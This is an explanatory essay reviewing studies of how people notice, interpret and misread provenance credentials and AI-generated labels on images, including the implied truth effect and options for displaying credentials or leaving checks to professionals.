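So far, social networks have mostly built labels, such as "AI info" or "Captured with a camera", which leave the decision to the viewer. A label helps only if the viewer notices it, understands it and draws a sensible conclusion about the picture. Researchers have tested labels since 2020, nearly always in online experiments that pay people a small amount to rate posts. They have learned a good deal about how people interpret labels but very little about whether people notice them.

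### Whether anyone looks

No publisher or social network seems to have released figures on how often people open a credential. The closest figure is Google's count of SynthID checks, which is tiny compared with the number of files Google watermarks and includes only checks that people deliberately made.

The BBC has tried credentials on real readers by attaching them to selected stories from BBC Verify, its fact-checking team. It tested several ways of displaying them before settling on a drop-down panel. *Does provenance build trust?* reports a "primarily neutral impact on trust", with some signs of an increase. This result is more believable because the BBC helped found C2PA and would presumably have liked a better one.

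Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance* reports that teams in Norway and the United States repeated the project with similar results. The BBC also found that showing people where an image came from added little when they already had at least a medium level of trust in it. Labels may therefore do more for a picture from an unfamiliar source than for one on the site of a broadcaster people already trust.

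Experimenters usually point provenance labels out to participants so that they don't miss them. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed participants an illustrated introduction to the labels before testing them. Several still complained that the icon was hard to see, and a couple said they would have missed it without the introduction. Experiments like this measure the effect of labels people have already noticed, so they probably overstate the effect the same labels would have in a real feed. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, similarly notes in *Helping users to assess content online* that the effects it found in its own experiment might differ on live platforms or over longer periods.

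### Reading "signed" as "true"

People who notice a label often think it means more than it does. For *Designing Indicators to Combat Fake Media*, Sherman, Redmiles and Stokes (2020) designed labels that tell viewers whether software has confirmed a video's source. They interviewed 24 Americans about how they judge news, developed designs with 19 people, and refined them with five experts. Then they showed the labels to 1,456 paid online workers, who ticked every statement that matched what they thought a label meant. The table shows the results for four labels on videos from an outlet called XYC News.

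| Label | The source is confirmed (intended meaning) | The outlet is trustworthy | The video is accurate | Ticked only the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green tick, "Confirmed Source: XYC News" | 49% | 53% | 33% | 16% |
| Green tick, "Confirmed Source: Video published by XYC News" | 64% | 48% | 38% | 22% |
| Green border, same longer sentence | 57% | 36% | 34% | 24% |
| Green tick, "Verified Source: Video published by XYC News" | 55% | 48% | 38% | 15% |

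The participants knew nothing about XYC News except its name, yet about half of those who saw a green tick took it to mean that the outlet was trustworthy, which a signature can't establish. A longer sentence and the word "confirmed" both helped, but even with the best label, more than three-quarters of people had at least one extra or mistaken idea about what it meant. When people saw an orange exclamation mark and "Unconfirmed Source", 39% concluded that the video was inaccurate, though the label didn't mean that.

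Sherman and colleagues compared their labels with the warning Facebook used in 2017 for disputed stories, and found that people overinterpreted the warning about as often as the labels. They measured only how people interpreted the labels, so the study doesn't show whether a better-worded label would stop anybody from believing a fake.

Some confusion starts before anyone sees a label. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that C2PA's advocates, in promotional material and public statements, have sometimes overstated what it delivers. Someone who has heard that Content Credentials expose deepfakes will naturally take a valid credential as proof that a picture is real.

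### Damaged records on honest pictures

Feng and colleagues, including researchers at Adobe and the BBC, both C2PA members, tested labels based on C2PA's design guidance. They showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a mock social media feed. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted each picture or video and how much they agreed with the claim attached to it. Then they saw the same feed with an icon on every post that opened a short history of the file, and rated everything again.

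About half of the participants saw only complete and valid histories. The rest saw some posts with histories marked "incomplete", meaning that part was missing, or "invalid", meaning that the history had failed the check. The next table shows how average ratings changed between the two rounds. An honest post is one whose picture supports its claim.

| Record shown | Trust in honest posts | Belief in honest claims | Trust in deceptive posts | Belief in deceptive claims |
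|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, in a feed with only normal records | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.24 | −0.35 |
| Normal, in a feed with some damaged records | +0.19 | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.66 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 | −0.68 | −0.57 |

The invalid mark reduced trust in honest posts more than in deceptive ones, partly because people had trusted the honest posts more to begin with. An intact record raised trust in honest posts only when other records in the feed were damaged. In the feed where all records were intact, the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

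The labels worked best on deceptive composites, which are pictures made by combining two or more others. Trust in these fell by 0.65 to 0.75 points and belief in their claims by 0.82 to 0.92, which brought people closer to the truth. The provenance record was directly relevant to these claims because it showed that the scene came from several pictures.

Everyone rated the feed without labels first, so part of each change in ratings may come from seeing the posts a second time. Comparing the two groups avoids this problem. Trust in one honest news article fell 1.13 points further when its record was invalid than when it was normal, and trust in another fell 0.48 points further when its record was incomplete. But only two posts in the experiment had an invalid record and two an incomplete one, so these differences could depend heavily on which posts the team chose.

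Participants rated their understanding of the labels at 4.1 out of 5 on average, but their comments suggest that many were overconfident. One liked the colour change because it showed "there could be a problem with the image", when it actually signalled a problem with the provenance record. Feng and colleagues describe this as confusing the credibility of the record with that of the picture. The mistake matters because honest publishers' records sometimes expire or stop matching the picture, as IPTC found on news sites.

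### What an AI label does to a claim

Most provenance labels people see today concern AI. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested AI labels on 1,354 people, half in the United States and half in the EU. Each person judged whether the claims in 24 posts, taken or adapted from fact-checking sites, were true. Half of the posts had AI-generated pictures and half had pictures made by people, and each half contained equal numbers of true and false claims.

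The researchers split the participants into three groups. One saw no labels, one saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture, and one saw the same label with a third of the posts mislabelled. The posts paired true and false claims with both AI and non-AI pictures. This mattered because an earlier experiment had used only misleading AI pictures, so any label that made people more suspicious would have looked like a success.

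| Picture | Claim | How labels changed the share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made | False | Rose |
| AI-made | True | Fell |
| Made by people | False | Fell |
| Made by people | True | No clear change |

People treated the label on an AI picture as a judgment of whether the claim was true. They became more suspicious of all labeled claims, including true ones, and less suspicious of false claims that came with ordinary photographs. The benefit was also modest. People correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't.

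To see whether labels improved judgement overall, Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a standard measure of how well somebody can tell two things apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Each person's score is the gap between the share of true claims they accept and the share of false claims they accept, after each share is converted to a distance along a bell curve. Someone who guesses scores zero. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. If people had to pick the true claim from a pair containing one true and one false, those scores would correspond to choosing correctly about 63% of the time without labels and 61% with them. The drop is small and only just statistically significant, but the labels did not help people separate true claims from false ones.

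Participants in the experiment were told to look for false claims, which may have made them rely on any available clue. They were also asked about each claim directly, whereas people scrolling through a feed rarely stop to decide whether they believe something. Still, three-quarters of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms. In the group where every AI picture had a correct label, 67% believed they had noticed unlabelled AI pictures, so they were judging the system's reliability partly on mistakes it hadn't made.

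Other research on AI labels covers mostly text. In an experiment described in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), half of a representative sample of British adults saw an article with an AI label. They thought it less accurate than those who saw it without the label, but the broader effects were limited. The representative sample matters because earlier studies with volunteers had given mixed results.

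The effect of a label also depends on what else people think they are seeing. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and others in which everyone read the same Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed the set was a mix of human and AI writing. Labels may therefore have a stronger effect in today's mixed feeds than in a feed that people assumed was all AI.

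### What labels do to everything without one

The fall in accuracy on ordinary photographs with false claims resembles an earlier finding about fact-checking. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 news headlines, half of them false. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate), these participants rated the tagged headlines 0.187 on average, while people who saw no tags rated false headlines 0.220. But the tags also made the untagged false headlines slightly more believable, with an average rating of 0.229.

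Pennycook and colleagues showed mathematically that a perfectly rational reader would make the same inference. AI labels allow a similar one. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 realistic pictures in a feed come from AI and the network labels a third of them. Of the 934 pictures without a label, 134 come from AI, or about 14%, compared with 20% of all the pictures, so a missing label is weak evidence that a picture is real. A viewer who wrongly believes the network catches 90% would reason just as soundly but put the figure at about 2%.

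A second experiment used a bright red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Both effects were larger than in the first experiment. Without stamps, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines were stamped, people would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped ones.

These figures allow a rough break-even calculation. If warnings cut belief or sharing by w points for each tagged falsehood and raise it by u points for each untagged one, they help overall only when the tagged share exceeds

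u / (u + w)

The threshold comes to 21% with the figures from the first experiment and 32% with those from the second. Pennycook and colleagues put it at about a third.

Social networks are close to that level for deepfakes. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and experts examined 500 of them. Only 33% of the deepfakes they identified on sensitive subjects carried a label from the platform, and the median deepfake had 160,000 views. An AI label is milder than a "FALSE" stamp, so the thresholds may not transfer exactly. But many misleading posts use real photographs with false captions, and even perfect detection wouldn't put an AI label on those. The labelled share of all misleading posts is therefore lower than 33%, and the labels could be making people less accurate overall.

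Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy for the implied truth effect. They stamped some true headlines "TRUE" as well, so that a missing stamp clearly meant nobody had checked the headline. The effect disappeared and slightly reversed. People were willing to share 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines, fewer than with no stamps at all, and 35.2% of the unstamped true ones, down from about 40%.

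Media labeling seems to be heading toward one label for AI pictures and another for camera pictures. This would discourage people from trusting anything without a label. Some of that distrust would fall on honest photographers who don't have a signing camera, as it did on unstamped true headlines. If networks adopt both labels, they will need a neutral message for everything else, because people will otherwise make up their own minds about what a missing label means.

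### Ways to show a credential

A small icon is the simplest option and takes up little of the screen. Feng and colleagues tested a bare icon, an icon with a short phrase, and an icon with a phrase and the signer's name. They also varied the phrase, using "Content Credentials", "Content History" and two others. Across the 18 versions, they found no significant difference in trust, belief or self-rated understanding. This suggests that renaming the icon won't help much, though design may still matter, since all the participants had already seen an explanation.

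A plain sentence has better support. In the study by Sherman and colleagues, lengthening "Confirmed Source: XYC News" to state what XYC News had done raised the share of correct readings from 49% to 64%. Unlike an icon, a sentence can also state the limits of a credential. None of these studies seems to have tested a sentence such as "This shows who published the video, not whether it is accurate", though that would be an obvious experiment.

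C2PA's approach is layered detail, in which an icon or sentence opens a fuller history, and the BBC's panel is similar. Layered detail suits people who want to investigate. Participants in Feng's study asked for explanations of terms like "incomplete" and also for red, amber and green signals they could read at a glance. Feng and colleagues warn that such colours would worsen the confusion between a sound provenance record and a truthful picture, and suggest leaving colour out of early versions.

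*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes a prototype that extends layered labeling. Creators mark the parts of a picture that AI changed and explain why. Viewers can read the explanation, see the creator's past disclosures and blur the altered areas. Fifteen creators and 15 viewers tried the prototype with pictures about the US-Iran conflict. Viewers used this information to judge posts, but they did not always trust what a picture showed, even when they approved of its disclosure.

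Careful viewers should behave this way, and Feng's participants mostly didn't. But LeeYouk had few viewers, and they were studying nine posts closely. Detail can also hurt a publisher. LeeYouk cites a study in which fuller disclosures about AI in news made readers check sources more but reduced their trust and willingness to subscribe, even though they said they preferred the detail.

Creators have reasons to avoid labels, because honestly disclosing AI use can count against them. One creator, who had used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout, told LeeYouk that people would see a label, assume AI had made the whole post, and scroll past. LeeYouk also cites Schilke and Reimann, who found across 13 experiments that people trust someone less if they disclose using AI.

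The remaining option is to show a warning only when the provenance record conflicts with the post. A social network might do this when somebody posts a picture as a photograph but its record names an AI generator, or when the capture date is years before the event in the caption. The idea comes from browsers, where full-page warnings changed behaviour but small marks did not. None of these studies tested such a warning on media. Sherman's participants disliked designs that made them click before watching a video, so the researchers left those designs out of the survey.

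A warning for every failed check would be a poor substitute. The "invalid" mark in Feng's study had a strong effect, but it lowered belief in honest posts as well as deceptive ones. Such warnings would also catch few forgers, who can delete the provenance record.

This supports the advice of Young and colleagues that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results. If software treats a damaged record like a missing one, an honest publisher whose picture no longer matches its record after resizing faces no extra penalty. Young and colleagues would let forensic investigators, who can weigh a partial match, see the weaker signals, and would show viewers where in the picture an edit occurred, with a thumbnail of the earlier version where possible. Feng's results on composites suggest that this would help viewers, because those who see the original scene don't have to guess what "edited"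 means.

Young and colleagues also ask C2PA to base its display rules on research and use them consistently across platforms. They ask regulators to adopt one standard visible mark. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that label designs still differ substantially among the four networks they audited.

### Why the software can't decide for the viewer

A browser can refuse a bad connection because the user asked for a particular address and the browser can check whether the certificate covers it. Someone looking at a picture in a feed has made no such request. They want to know whether the event in the caption happened, and the provenance manifest doesn't contain that information.

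Software would have a hard time ranking edits by how suspicious they are, as two examples from Feng and colleagues show. Magazines printed a version of John Filo's Pulitzer-winning photograph of the 1970 Kent State shootings that was retouched for aesthetic reasons, which didn't change the story it told. In 2018, after France won the football World Cup, people shared a picture of the team at the presidential palace in which the Black players seemed to stand in the second row. Accusations of discrimination followed, but the picture was cropped, and the original showed Black players in the front row.

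Software that flagged retouching would have flagged the accurate picture, which was retouched, and passed the misleading one, which was cropped. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines treat cropping as a standard edit, not manipulation, and distinguish it from edits that change a picture's meaning. A person can see that this crop changed the meaning, but the manifest would record only that the picture was cropped.

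Viewers also have to decide what a signer's name implies. Some of Feng's participants weren't sure whether "Getty Images" meant that a picture was a stock photo, and one thought "Adobe" meant that somebody had manipulated it. Others found the names useful, including one who said that seeing that reputable news organisations had made the pictures "greatly helped me determine if they were real". Whether a signature reassures readers depends on what they already think of the signer. A browser maker can block a forged certificate for everyone, but if a software maker chose which newspapers deserve belief, many users would reject that editorial choice.

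### Leaving the checks to professionals

If ordinary viewers misread credentials, perhaps news organizations should check them instead. A picture editor can check the camera's record once, telephone the photographer, compare the scene with other footage and then publish. The newspaper's readers benefit without knowing that C2PA exists, much as bank customers benefit from website certificates they have never looked at. People in Sherman's interviews already relied on a story's source to judge it, so they would not have to change how they judge news.

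BBC News Labs' *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust* describes a system the BBC is building to put the results of BBC Verify's checks into the published picture or video. Readers can open the results, but journalists do the checks whether or not anyone looks. Since the labels had a mostly neutral effect on readers' trust, the internal checking may be more valuable than the labels. Japan's trial, in which signing tools cut fact-checkers' work, supports this.

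Courts could use credentials in a similar way. A judge can order someone to hand over the original file, which avoids the problem of stripping, and lawyers can question the person who took the picture. An expert can explain that an image marked "invalid" had an expired certificate but was not altered, whereas an ordinary viewer sees only the label. Golaszewski's warning against treating C2PA records as legal evidence still applies, but a court is much better equipped than a social media user to discount a bad record.

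Platforms can check far more pictures than people can, and have started doing so. Earlier audits found that creators had applied most of the AI labels on social networks. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that all four networks they examined now apply labels automatically, and that the platforms' share of the labels has grown. The networks still labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard AI signals. A platform can also act without showing viewers anything, such as by asking an uploader to explain a conflict before the post goes out.

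Leaving the checking to others fits the evidence better than putting an icon on every picture and hoping that people learn to read it, but viewers would then have to trust whoever does the checking. People in Höltervennhoff's focus groups worried that platforms would apply labels selectively, and some said that repeated mistakes would make them doubt the news outlets that shared the pictures. Public credentials are useful even if few people open them, because a rival newsroom or a researcher can repeat a check and expose careless work.

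Labeling media quickly enough is a harder problem. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked email showing that in 2017 Facebook took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers disputed it. Software can read a manifest instantly, but a person has to check whether a caption is true, and most of the audience may have seen the picture by then.

Private messages may never reach a professional. One of LeeYouk's interviewees described struggling to correct a parent who had shared fabricated footage. If that footage had arrived in Google Messages with its provenance record intact, the app could have shown the parent how the file was made but, as Sood points out, not whether it was real.
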